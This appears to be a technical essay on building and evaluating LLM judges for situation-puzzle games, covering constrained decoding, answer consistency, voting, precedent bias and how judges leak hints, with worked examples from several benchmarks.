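Suppose the player asks whether the child misjudged Ah Xing's age. The correct answer is "yes", and for simplicity each label is a single token. The numbers below are invented. In case A, the judge is about to output a label. In case B, it is about to write a sentence first, such as "The child took him for a pupil, so yes".

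| Next token | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| irrelevant | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| all other tokens | 0.36 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

In case A, the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.64, so the probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.64, or about 0.78. The model still prefers "yes", and the software removes only filler. In case B, the permitted tokens total 0.10. The software discards the other 0.90, including the sentence that would have ended in the right answer, and "no" becomes the most likely label.

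*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) makes the general form of this argument. The distortion depends on how much probability the model had placed on permitted continuations, and the losses accumulate over a long output. A one-word answer leaves little room for that, but case B shows that a single step can be enough to distort the answer.

If a label takes several tokens, the software repeats the step until the label is complete. The software needs access to the probabilities unless the provider does the masking. Among the commercial models Lee and colleagues tested, those not from OpenAI offered constrained decoding only for JSON, so a builder using one as a judge would put the label in a JSON field.

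### The dispute over format and reasoning

The argument over whether format restrictions harm reasoning began in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues, which tested restrictions to JSON, XML and YAML. According to the summary in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), it found that the restrictions significantly harmed reasoning and that stricter ones did more harm. The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models had not been tested under equivalent conditions. The company had a commercial interest in the answer, but later experiments support a good part of its complaint.

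Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Across mathematics, science and logic problems, six open-weight models averaged 61.5% without a required format. Requesting a format lowered the average to 57.3%, and enforcing it as well lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the mask can't reduce the chance of a correct answer, provided that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. This is because the mask divides the probability of the correct answer by $Z$, which is never more than 1. In case B, the chance that the next token is "yes" rises from 3% to 30%.

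This result is compatible with *The Hidden Cost* because the two papers define success differently. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, including the sentence ending in "so yes". Masking therefore does no harm if the builder's software would discard that sentence anyway, but it may lower accuracy considerably if the software could have read the answer from it.

The mask must permit the correct answer, which is especially important for judges. If the labels are "yes" and "no", masking can't produce a correct answer about whether Ah Xing lives alone, and only guarantees that the made-up answer has the right format.

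Masking can improve answers when the set of permitted answers is well chosen. In tests on open models of up to 27 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that ruling out impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so the mask required exactly four letters. Restricting a judge to a set of labels is similar but rules out less, because "yes" and "no" are both well-formed answers to almost any question.

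Newer commercial models seem to have little trouble with formats. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok-4.1-fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost nothing on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a specific format. Grok-4.1-fast, which Yue and colleagues used as their puzzle judge, improved by 2.5 percentage points, and by 4.3 with enforced JSON. But GPT-5.4-nano fell by 59 points on mathematics under enforced XML, writing placeholders instead of working out the answers. It had no such problem with enforced JSON. A builder should test the judge in the exact format it will use.

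*Capacity, Not Format* also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Format may matter more for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that managing the format can take up a material part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. It also warns of wrong answers that fit the schema, which a parser would accept.

On this evidence, the format itself is a minor risk for a judge built on a capable recent model, but giving the judge no room to reason is a more serious risk.

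### Private reasoning and a one-word answer

The usual remedy is to let the judge reason freely in private and restrict only its final answer to the labels. In case B, the judge would finish its sentence about the child thinking Ah Xing is a pupil before the mask took effect. By then, most of the probability should be on "yes".

*The Hidden Cost* tested this by having models write an unconstrained draft before the constrained answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines both steps in a single pass, applying the mask only after the model has finished reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens to the output.

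Lee and colleagues compared two ways of separating the reasoning from the format. The first used a second call to the model to reformat a free-form answer, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. The second had the model generate private reasoning before the formatted answer. It brought larger gains on average and improved accuracy in 43 comparisons, but reduced it in 11. A second call is the safer choice if the builder can accept roughly twice as many tokens.

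The TurtleSoup-Bench and AMA-Bench prompts both forbid the judge from writing out its reasoning. Under the AMA-Bench prompt, the grader must reply with only "yes" or "no" and not include "any thinking process". It still agreed with the human labels on 92.7% of the 300 answers, so a model can compare a finished answer with a reference quite well in one word. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for the same grader with reasoning switched on, so the ban's effect on agreement is unknown. Their task also doesn't require the grader to answer new questions about a story.

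Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Such a model can't work through an arbitrarily long chain of steps before it answers. This limit hardly matters for deciding whether the child misjudged Ah Xing's age, which takes one short inference.

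In tasks like the mathematics task of Yue and colleagues, the judge needs space to write out its reasoning before it answers. One problem printed in the paper starts with a list of distinct whole numbers. Each day's move replaces two numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x+y$ and $-x-y$, and the aim is to reach all zeros. The model being tested asked whether this is impossible when every number in the list is odd, and the judge correctly answered "no". The reference solution doesn't mention odd numbers, but it shows that any list containing a number and its opposite can reach all zeros. To justify "no" from this, the judge has to find a list of odd numbers that contains such a pair, like $-1$, $1$ and $3$.

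## Keeping answers to similar questions consistent

Players rarely repeat a question exactly, but they often ask a similar one to check an idea or clarify an answer. Restricting the judge to a few labels doesn't prevent contradictions, because two answers can each use an allowed label and still conflict. A builder can test for this by asking the judge related questions before any player does.

### Five tests

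In the table, $a(q)$ is the judge's answer to question $q$, and $a(q\mid h_t)$ is its answer when the question comes in round $t$, after the conversation $h_t$.

| Test | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | $a_1(q)=a_2(q)$ for two identical calls | "Did the child misjudge Ah Xing's age?", twice |
| Paraphrase | $a(q)=a(q')$ if $q$ and $q'$ mean the same | The same question and "Was the child wrong about how old Ah Xing is?" |
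| Negation | $a(q)=\text{yes}$ exactly when $a(\text{not } q)=\text{no}$ | "Is Ah Xing a pupil?" and "Is it true that Ah Xing is not a pupil?" |
| Implication | If $q$ implies $r$, then $a(q)=\text{yes}$ requires $a(r)=\text{yes}$ | "Is he over 25?" and "Is he an adult?" |
| Position | $a(q\mid h_3)=a(q\mid h_{15})$ | "Is he an adult?" in round 3 and again in round 15 |

The repeat test keeps everything else the same, so it detects only random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures this with the flip rate:

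$$\text{flip rate}=1-\frac{\text{runs that give the most common answer}}{\text{all runs}}$$

A judge that answers "yes" in nine runs out of ten has a flip rate of 10% on that question.

The negation test needs careful wording. "No" in reply to "Isn't Ah Xing a pupil?" normally means he isn't one, so "Is it true that he is not a pupil?" is safer. The test should exclude two-part questions, because "both" is a natural answer to such a question and to its negation.

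Implication also limits when the judge may answer "unknown". If Ah Xing is not an adult, he can't be over 25, so a judge that answers "no" to whether he is an adult must also answer "no" to whether he is over 25. With the labels "yes", "no" and "unknown", the two questions have nine possible combinations of answers, and three break the rule: over 25 "yes" with adult "no", over 25 "yes" with adult "unknown", and over 25 "unknown" with adult "no".

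A judge that answers "unknown" to everything passes all five tests, so they are useful only alongside a check of accuracy.

### The contradiction rate

In a game of $n$ questions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which makes 190 pairs for 20 questions. Most have nothing to do with each other. Whether it rained and whether the child was rude can have any combination of answers. The contradiction rate therefore counts only linked pairs, meaning those in which one answer restricts the other:

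$$\text{contradiction rate}=\frac{\text{linked pairs with incompatible answers}}{\text{all linked pairs}}$$

Suppose 12 of the 190 pairs are linked and two of those have incompatible answers. The contradiction rate is 2/12, or about 17%. Dividing by 190 would give about 1% and make the judge look much more consistent than it is.

Checking answers in pairs can miss contradictions among three or more. In the game about the three brothers that Yue and colleagues print, the player asked whether the second brother usually slept in the middle of the bed, and then whether the eldest did. The judge correctly answered "no" to both. A third "no", for the narrator, would be consistent with either answer alone but not with both, since one of the three has to be in the middle. Twenty questions form 1,140 triples, too many to check by hand, so a builder might check only groups of questions on the same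 subject, such as who slept where.

### The accident in "The Last Rose"

Zhou and colleagues print a complete 30-question game from TurtleSoup-Bench called "The Last Rose". After a quarrel, the narrator's lover sends roses and a card that says "Sorry". The narrator ignores the card and regrets it a few days later. These are rounds 9 to 19, with the questions shortened:

| Round | Question | Answer |
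|---|---|---|
| 9 | Did the regret come from learning that the lover had an accident? | yes |
| 10 | Did the accident directly cause the lover's death? | no |
| 11 | Is the lover still alive? | no |
| 12 | Did the accident indirectly cause the death? | no |
| 13 | Was it suicide? | no |
| 14 | Did an illness cause the death? | yes |
| 15 | Did the diagnosis come before the flowers? | yes |
| 16 | Was the accident directly related to the illness (e.g. a worsening or death)? | yes |
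| 17 | Did the accident's worsening of the illness hasten the death? | unknown |
| 18 | Did the accident happen after the lover left the narrator? | yes |
| 19 | Was the accident a sudden health crisis that put the lover in hospital? | no |

Most of these answers can be reconciled. The lover could have died of an illness diagnosed earlier, after an accident that played no part in the death. Even the "yes" in round 16 fits if the illness led to the accident, for example by making the lover weak enough to fall.

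Rounds 12 and 17 are much harder to reconcile. Most people would say that an accident indirectly caused a death if it hastened the death by worsening an illness. The judge had ruled out an indirect cause in round 12, so it should have answered "no" in round 17. Answering "unknown" instead produced one of the three forbidden combinations. One could argue that hastening a death that was coming anyway isn't causing it, but few players would think of that.

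"The accident" could also be the death itself, which is how the player reads it in the notes after round 25. This reading explains rounds 10 and 12, because a death doesn't cause itself, and it leaves round 17 without a sensible answer. But the player also takes an earlier answer, that the lover "left" the narrator, to mean that the lover died. Round 18 would then place the death after itself, so the reading works only if the lover first walked out and died later.

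The likely cause is that the judge's prompt includes none of the earlier questions or answers, so the judge had to work out again in every round what "the accident" meant. If the explanation mentions no accident, the judge could easily have taken the word to mean the illness in one round and the death in another. Random variation is an unlikely cause, since Zhou and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The confusion hurt the player, which used seven of the eleven rounds from 10 to 20 to ask about the accident.

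### How much rewording changes answers

The best measurements of the paraphrase problem come from ordinary question answering. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems from four benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question and discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then checked that each rewording asked for the same information, and a second, smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% of them asked exactly the same thing. The 13 models ran without random sampling, so differences between answers came almost entirely from the wording.

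Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points. The answers to individual questions were far less stable:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority over wordings | Original differs from majority | At least two different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, short factual questions | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
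| Qwen3 1.7B, common misconceptions | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, school mathematics | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

The labels here are "correct", "incorrect" and, for the factual questions, "not attempted". In the third row, the label changed for almost a quarter of the questions, but accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. In the mathematics rows, two different wrong numbers both count as "incorrect", so the last column understates how often the answers themselves changed.

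A puzzle judge has an easier task because it has the solution and doesn't need to recall a fact or do a long calculation. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were also more stable, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for a strong judge. But changes in a judge's answers can also cancel out in its overall score. A judge that scores 95% on a test with one wording per question may still answer many of those questions differently when a player rewords them.

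Faghih and colleagues also tried having the model write its own paraphrases before answering, as a remedy. On the factual questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. A similar change would make a judge worse, because it would give fewer "unknown" answers but invent many more facts.

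### The same rule, alone and in a list

A judge can also change its reading of a rule when other rules surround it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations between users and AI systems and asked whether each conversation broke any of 57 rules, adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They then asked about every rule in a separate call. If breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, the two procedures should agree. With "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a judge is inconsistent on conversation $s$ when

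$$Y_C(s)\neq \max_i Y_{c_i}(s)$$

where $Y_C$ is its verdict on the whole set and $Y_{c_i}$ its verdict on rule $i$ alone. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no major violations when it saw all 57.

Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with the full set, and the judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set.

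Making the judge go through the rules one at a time before giving its verdict reduced inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reason seems to be that the judges were already combining their rulings into a verdict correctly. When they listed a ruling for each rule, the overall verdict matched the list almost perfectly, but the listed rulings differed from those the same judge gave in separate calls.

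Training worked better: Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the original model's rulings on each rule separately. On conversations it hadn't seen in training, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its rulings on single rules, so it hadn't just learned to always give the same answer. The method only works if the builder can modify the model's weights, and it teaches the model to agree with its original rulings even when they were wrong.

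Rewriting the rules also improved consistency without any change to the judge. Two automatically revised rule sets, both with added rules about which rules take priority, made 17.8% and 21.4% of unseen conversations newly consistent and 4.0% newly inconsistent. A puzzle judge's prompt has far fewer than 57 rules, but the same approach applies, which means keeping the list short and stating which rule takes priority when two conflict.

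### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's answers more consistent at no extra cost, but some random variation remains. Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 tasks. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one task still had a flip rate of 50%. The remaining variation probably came from the provider's hardware and the way it batches requests, which a user can't control. Some commercial models don't offer the temperature setting.

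Larger models may need less help staying consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on that question if at least nine answers agreed. At a temperature of 0.3, small models were typically consistent on 50–80% of questions, while three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96–99%. One of the three, Llama-3.3-70B, gave consistent but wrong answers to 18% of all questions.

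Temperature has little effect on inconsistency between different questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often two Qwen3 models contradicted themselves when comparing pairs of answers. On the harder set, the smaller model's instability score stayed at about 0.38 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. A judge at temperature 0 gives the same reply to the same text, but it may still reply differently to a paraphrase.

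### Voting

A builder can also ask the judge the same question several times and use the most common answer. If each of three calls is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two are:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.007$$

That gives an error rate of 0.7% but triples the number of calls. For 46 puzzles of up to 20 rounds each, the maximum rises from 920 to 2,760 calls per player.

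The calls are not really independent, however. Suppose the judge misreads the same 4% of questions on every call and makes random slips on about 1%. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the misreadings, so the error rate falls only from 5% to about 4%.

Using different models for the votes helps less than one might hope. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine contained about 2.2 independent votes' worth of information, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put the figure at 3.51 for ten judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The usual formula for the effective number of votes, with $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, is

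$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ten judges, a correlation of only 0.21 is enough to reduce the effective number to about 3.5.

Voting can even create a contradiction. The puzzle describes Ah Xing as having nothing to do, and he is delighted to look young. Three calls might reasonably disagree about what follows:

| | Is he out of work? | Is he vain? | Is he both out of work and vain? |
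|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Call 2 | yes | no | no |
| Call 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers within each call are consistent with each other, but the majority answers are not. Voting therefore works well for correcting random errors on single questions, but poorly for linked questions.

### A table of rulings and a list of facts

A program can guarantee identical answers to identical questions by storing each ruling in a table and returning it when the question comes up again. If all players share the table, they all get the same rulings. But a wrong ruling then reaches every player who asks that question, and a table that requires exact matches misses almost every paraphrase.

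Matching new questions to old ones by meaning extends the table but adds a new source of error. "Was Ah Xing a pupil?" and "Did the child think Ah Xing was a pupil?" share most of their words but have opposite answers, so similar wording is not enough to establish a match. The checks that Faghih and colleagues used are more reliable, especially the requirement that each version imply the other. Even so, human annotators did not accept a few per cent of the pairs that passed. Those pairs were deliberately written as paraphrases, so players' questions, which are not, will be harder to match. When a match is in doubt, the program should treat the question as new.

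Showing the judge similar past rulings can sway its decision towards them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with borderline refund and warranty requests. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six runs. With three similar past cases marked "deny", it approved none, and with the same three marked "approve", it approved all six. Across 65 requests, changing the marks from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points. In a repeat of the test, a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8.

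Newer and larger models did better, and Yao and colleagues detected no such pull toward past decisions in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect should also be smaller on questions with clear answers. But if a judge does follow its precedents, one bad ruling in the table can lead to others on questions that only resemble the original question.

A list of facts avoids some of these problems. Before the first game, the builder has a model break the hidden truth into short statements, such as "Ah Xing is nearly 30", "he is not a pupil" and "the child took him for a pupil", and a person checks them. The judge then answers from the list. Checking 15 statements takes a few minutes, while checking every possible question in advance would be impossible. The judge can still draw inconsistent inferences from the facts, and an error in the list will make its answers consistently wrong.

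### Whether the judge should see its earlier answers

A judge that sees the whole conversation knows what "the accident" refers to and can avoid contradicting itself, but its earlier answers may also bias its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after a run of earlier answers that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The earlier answers shifted the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, toward whichever answer had been more common. The effect was about twice as large on questions where the model was uncertain, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Earlier "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of earlier "yes" answers.

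This is awkward for puzzle judges, because most guesses are wrong and the history fills up with "no". But the effect is small, and counting the roughly 7% of replies that were unreadable in the least favourable way would nearly eliminate it. The earlier items were also unrelated to the new one, so they were no help in answering it, while a judge's earlier answers concern the same story and often bear on the next question. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item. This is sound advice for a grader, whose earlier scores can bias later ones, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) also warns, but "The Last Rose" suggests that a fresh context is not enough for a judge.

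A reasonable compromise uses three model calls. The first is given the conversation and rewrites the player's question so that it stands alone, replacing "the accident" with whatever the player means by it. The second answers the rewritten question from the hidden truth and the list of facts, without access to earlier answers. The third compares the new answer with the stored ones and flags contradictions. This roughly triples the cost, and the rewriting can distort a question, so the builder should log both the original and rewritten versions.

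### Repeating or correcting a mistake

The comparison will sometimes show that the earlier answer was wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly answered "no" in round 4, when the player asked whether the child misjudged Ah Xing's age. In round 9, the player asks whether the child took Ah Xing for a pupil.

If the judge repeats a wrong "no" to stay consistent, the player will probably never solve the puzzle. If it answers "yes" without comment, the player has two conflicting answers. A strong player may work out which is right, but a weaker one may discard the true answer. The judge should therefore answer truthfully and withdraw the earlier answer, using a fixed message such as "Correction: the answer to question 4 is yes". This gives the player only information it was already entitled to. The judge should decide whether to correct an answer by rereading the hidden truth, not because the player protests.

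The player has still wasted the rounds in between. Because the player is a model, the builder can delete everything after question 4, insert the right answer and let the player continue from there with no memory of the deleted rounds.

Corrections during play also favour players that ask a linked question, because only a linked question triggers the comparison. To be fair to all players, the builder can check every finished game by giving the judge all the questions from that game in a single call and comparing its answers with those given during play. Liao and colleagues found that answers within one call are largely consistent with each other but can differ from answers given in separate calls. A disagreement therefore doesn't show which answer is wrong, and somebody should check the hidden truth. If the answer given during play was wrong, the builder can rewind that game too.

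## Answering without giving hints

A judge can answer accurately and consistently and still make a puzzle too easy, because it sees the solution when it writes each reply and can leak hints. Leaks are harder to notice than wrong answers because they help the player do better than it should without adding anything false to the transcript.

### How leaks happen

The table shows five ways a judge could leak in Ah Xing's puzzle.

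| Leak | Player's question | Judge's reply | What the player learns beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words | Is Ah Xing a pupil? | "No, he only looks like one" | Nearly the whole solution |
| Mark of importance | Is he over 25? | "Yes", with a star | His age matters |
| "Irrelevant" that steers | Is he married? Is he under 20? | "Irrelevant", then "no" | His age matters and his marriage doesn't |
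| Revealing refusal | How old is he? | "That would spoil the puzzle" | His age matters |
| Generous reading | Did the child mix him up with somebody? | "Yes" | The child was wrong about him, although it didn't take him for any particular person |

A program that accepts only exact labels from the judge keeps extra words, and any hints in them, from reaching the player. Banning particular words is not enough. The judge's prompt in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* forbids naming the hidden city, but it describes the judge's role as helping the player find the city and sometimes allows free text. If the city is Paris, the judge could use that text to mention the Eiffel Tower without breaking a rule.

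The same prompt also lets the judge ask for clarification, which can give a hint just as a refusal can. If a player asks whether Ah Xing is young and the judge asks whether the player means his real age or how old he looks, the player has nearly solved the puzzle. A fixed message such as "Please ask a yes-or-no question" is safer, as long as the judge uses it for both important and unimportant topics.

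The judge may answer "irrelevant", which helps players rule out topics. In the hunter game printed by Chen and colleagues, the player asked whether the hunter was aiming at a large animal such as a bear. The judge answered "irrelevant", and the player never asked about the animal again. If the judge applies the label strictly, every other answer is a hint that the topic matters, so a player can find the important topics by making one false guess about each. Having the judge check whether a guess is true before checking whether it is relevant removes most of this leak too.

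No filter can catch the judge reading a question too generously, because its reply is only a label. In round 16 of the game about the three brothers, the player asked whether the narrator killed because he was used to being squeezed from both sides and could no longer sleep. The judge answered "yes". The hidden explanation mentions an empty side of the bed but no squeezing, so the judge credited the player with an idea that was only close to the right one.

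*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* measured something similar in its medical tasks, where the judge matches each question to an item on a diagnostic pathway. A manual check of 200 of the judge's replies found clear mismatches in 7%. Most often, the judge had matched the player's question to a related but different one. For example, it treated a question about the type of hair loss as one about whether it had lasted less than a year. A player can then receive a finding it never asked for. To limit this, the prompt can instruct the judge to answer "yes" only if the player's sentence is true as written, regardless of what the player seems to mean.

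### The Key Clue marker

The clearest measurement of how much a hint can help comes from the deliberate "Key Clue" marker in TurtleSoup-Bench, whose puzzles have 5.7 key clues on average. Zhou and colleagues removed the marker and, in separate runs, each main component of the player. They scored how well the player's final summary matched the hidden explanation.

| What they removed | Overall score | Drop |
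|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.14 | |
| Periodic review of the evidence | 51.76 | 5.38 |
| Adapting the strategy to the type of story | 51.07 | 6.07 |
| Choosing the best of three candidate questions | 49.80 | 7.34 |
| Key Clue marker | 46.73 | 10.41 |
| All the player's special components | 46.24 | 10.90 |

Removing the marker cost more than removing any other single component, although the marker contains no facts about the story.

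In "The Last Rose", the 30-question game about the flowers and the card, the judge marked 12 of the 14 "yes" answers, two of the 11 "no" answers and one of the five "unknown" answers. At those rates, the marker could add about 0.65 bits of information to each answer. In round 21, the player asked whether the card had only "Sorry" on it, and the judge answered "no" with a marker. The player's next seven questions were all about the card, although the first three got a plain "no". Without the earlier marker, those three answers might have led the player to try something else.

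A judge can give the same kind of hint by accident. If it replies "Yes, exactly!" to important questions and "Yes" to the rest, it reveals which clues are key. The experiment makes it plausible that even this small habit could change scores.

It doesn't show by how much, because Zhou and colleagues designed their player to use the marker. The player keeps marked answers in a separate list, uses that list when it reviews the evidence, and reconsiders the type of story after every three new key clues. Removing the marker also disabled all of this. An accidental hint would be less regular, and nobody would have told the player what it meant.

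Zhou and colleagues take the last row of the table to mean that the other components are useless without the marker, but they don't say whether the stripped-down player still received the marker. If it did, the marker was useless without the other components, and an ordinary player might gain little from it. Each puzzle was run only once, so the three-point difference between removing the marker and removing the choice of questions could also be due to chance.

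The marker can also draw attention to a wrong answer. In the puzzle about the co-workers in the desert, the judge's mistaken "no" in round 12 had a Key Clue marker.

### Forbidding hints, allowing them and giving them on purpose

Apart from the marker, the TurtleSoup-Bench prompt forbids hints. This makes sense if the test is meant to measure how well players ask questions, because they should then get information only by asking for it, and every player should get the same amount for the same question.

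Chen and colleagues take the opposite view. Under their guidelines, the judge's answers should "help guide the user", and the judge may offer "subtle hints" after a wrong submission. They argue that the medium and hard puzzles usually need guidance from the judge, and that a puzzle solvable without it tests specific knowledge more than lateral thinking. Human hosts often help in the same way.

A subtle hint can reveal a lot. In the hunter game, the judge rejected the avalanche explanation but told the player it was on the right track, named the missing detail and suggested asking about it. In Yue and colleagues' brothers game, the player got only the word "incorrect" and had to work out what was missing.

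If the judge decides when to hint and how much to give away, two players with equally good submissions may get different help. A builder who wants hints would do better to write them in advance and release them to every player at the same points in the game.

Other evaluations give guidance on purpose, to measure how well a model uses it. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues had an "interviewer" model compare the tested model's programs with a reference solution and write minimal hints. Each of the 55 tasks has several requirements, some of which depend on others. A requirement counts towards the score only if the program also meets every requirement it depends on. Without hints, one mistake in loading the data can hide whether the model can do the rest of the task. The interviewer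 guides the model past the mistake so that the later steps can be tested too.

The hints helped some models and harmed others. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, o4-mini's average score rose from 50.6 to 58.9, while GPT-4.1-mini's score as the tested model fell from 55.0 to 45.6. GPT-3.5's score dropped from 35.5 to 6.6, which Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute partly to its trouble rewriting complete solutions. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the hints, most models gained very little.

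Some of the gains probably came from the content of the hints. One printed hint gives the exact dataset, library function and configuration to use, "as shown in the reference solution". All the models improved most on requirements about datasets and software environments, where such detail is most useful. Rontogiannis and colleagues themselves warn that overly specific hints may reveal solutions.

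Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER*, instructed GPT-4o to help models notice their mistakes without giving them the correct answer. They argue that this resembles real use, in which people point out errors and ask for another try. After two rounds of feedback on mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy as the tested model rose from 44.4% to 63.6%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 8.2% to 34.6%. Llama-3.1-70B started behind Qwen2.5-Math, at 25.4% against 30.3%, but finished ahead, at 55.2% against 48.3%. Feedback can therefore change how models rank, so an evaluation that uses it should report scores from both before and after.

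### Truthful answers that help more or less

If the rules allow more than one truthful answer, a judge can favour a player just by choosing which one to give. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* compared three algorithmic oracles that differ only in how they make this choice. The *adversarial* oracle, which the main experiments used, leaves the player as many possibilities as it can, so it answered "true" when the player asked whether the shark lays eggs. The *cooperative* oracle would answer "false", which leaves fewer animals. The *random* oracle picks any permitted answer or replies "not sure".

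Four models repeated the gene-regulation tasks with the cooperative and random oracles. The measure was *final sufficiency*, the share of games in which the player gathered enough information to determine the answer, even if it then answered incorrectly. All four models scored highest with the cooperative oracle.

The main trends stayed the same. As the number of missing variables rose from one to four, final sufficiency fell by 25.0 to 39.0 percentage points with the cooperative oracle and by 29.7 to 41.9 points with the random one. Larger turn budgets still helped in 54 of 64 comparisons. Players that asked a useless first question and a useful second one still did about as well as those that started with a useful question.

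A builder can therefore use any of these policies to study such trends, but shouldn't compare absolute scores across policies. The adversarial policy has a further advantage in the logic tasks, where models' results depended less on whether the hidden answer was true or false than with the cooperative oracle.

In this experiment, every player faced the same policy. A language model judge has no fixed policy unless somebody writes one. On a question with two defensible answers, such as whether Ah Xing has met the child before, it may give one player a more helpful answer than another. The experiment didn't test the effect of such unequal treatment, which could easily change a ranking.

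### When the question contains the solution

Yue and colleagues also use their question-and-answer protocol on 52 hard mathematics problems from HLE, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The rules are the same as in the situation puzzles, except that the player asks about intermediate claims.

The printed game uses the problem mentioned earlier, in which each day's move replaces two numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x+y$ and $-x-y$. The list starts with $n$ distinct whole numbers between $-k$ and $k$, where $n$ is odd and at least 3. The player must count the starting lists that can't become all zeros after $n$ days.

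For example, the list $-1, 1, 3$ can reach all zeros in three days:

$$(-1,1,3)\to(0,0,3)\to(0,3,-3)\to(0,0,0)$$

The key fact is that a list can reach all zeros exactly when it contains 0 or a pair of opposite numbers. The impossible lists therefore consist of $n$ different absolute values chosen from 1 to $k$, each with either sign, which gives

$$\binom{k}{n}2^n$$

When $n$ and $k$ are both 3, that is 8 of the 35 possible lists.

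The player found the key fact in six questions, shortened here:

| Round | Claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is impossible if all the numbers are odd | no |
| 2 | It is possible exactly when the sum is zero and the list contains 0 | no |
| 3 | It is impossible if the sum isn't zero | no |
| 4 | For $n=3$, it is possible exactly when the list contains 0 | no |
| 5 | It is impossible if all the numbers are positive | yes |
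| 6 | It is possible exactly when the list contains 0 or a pair of opposites | yes |

In round 7, the judge accepted the player's formula. The player gave no proof of the key fact and openly relied on the judge's feedback.

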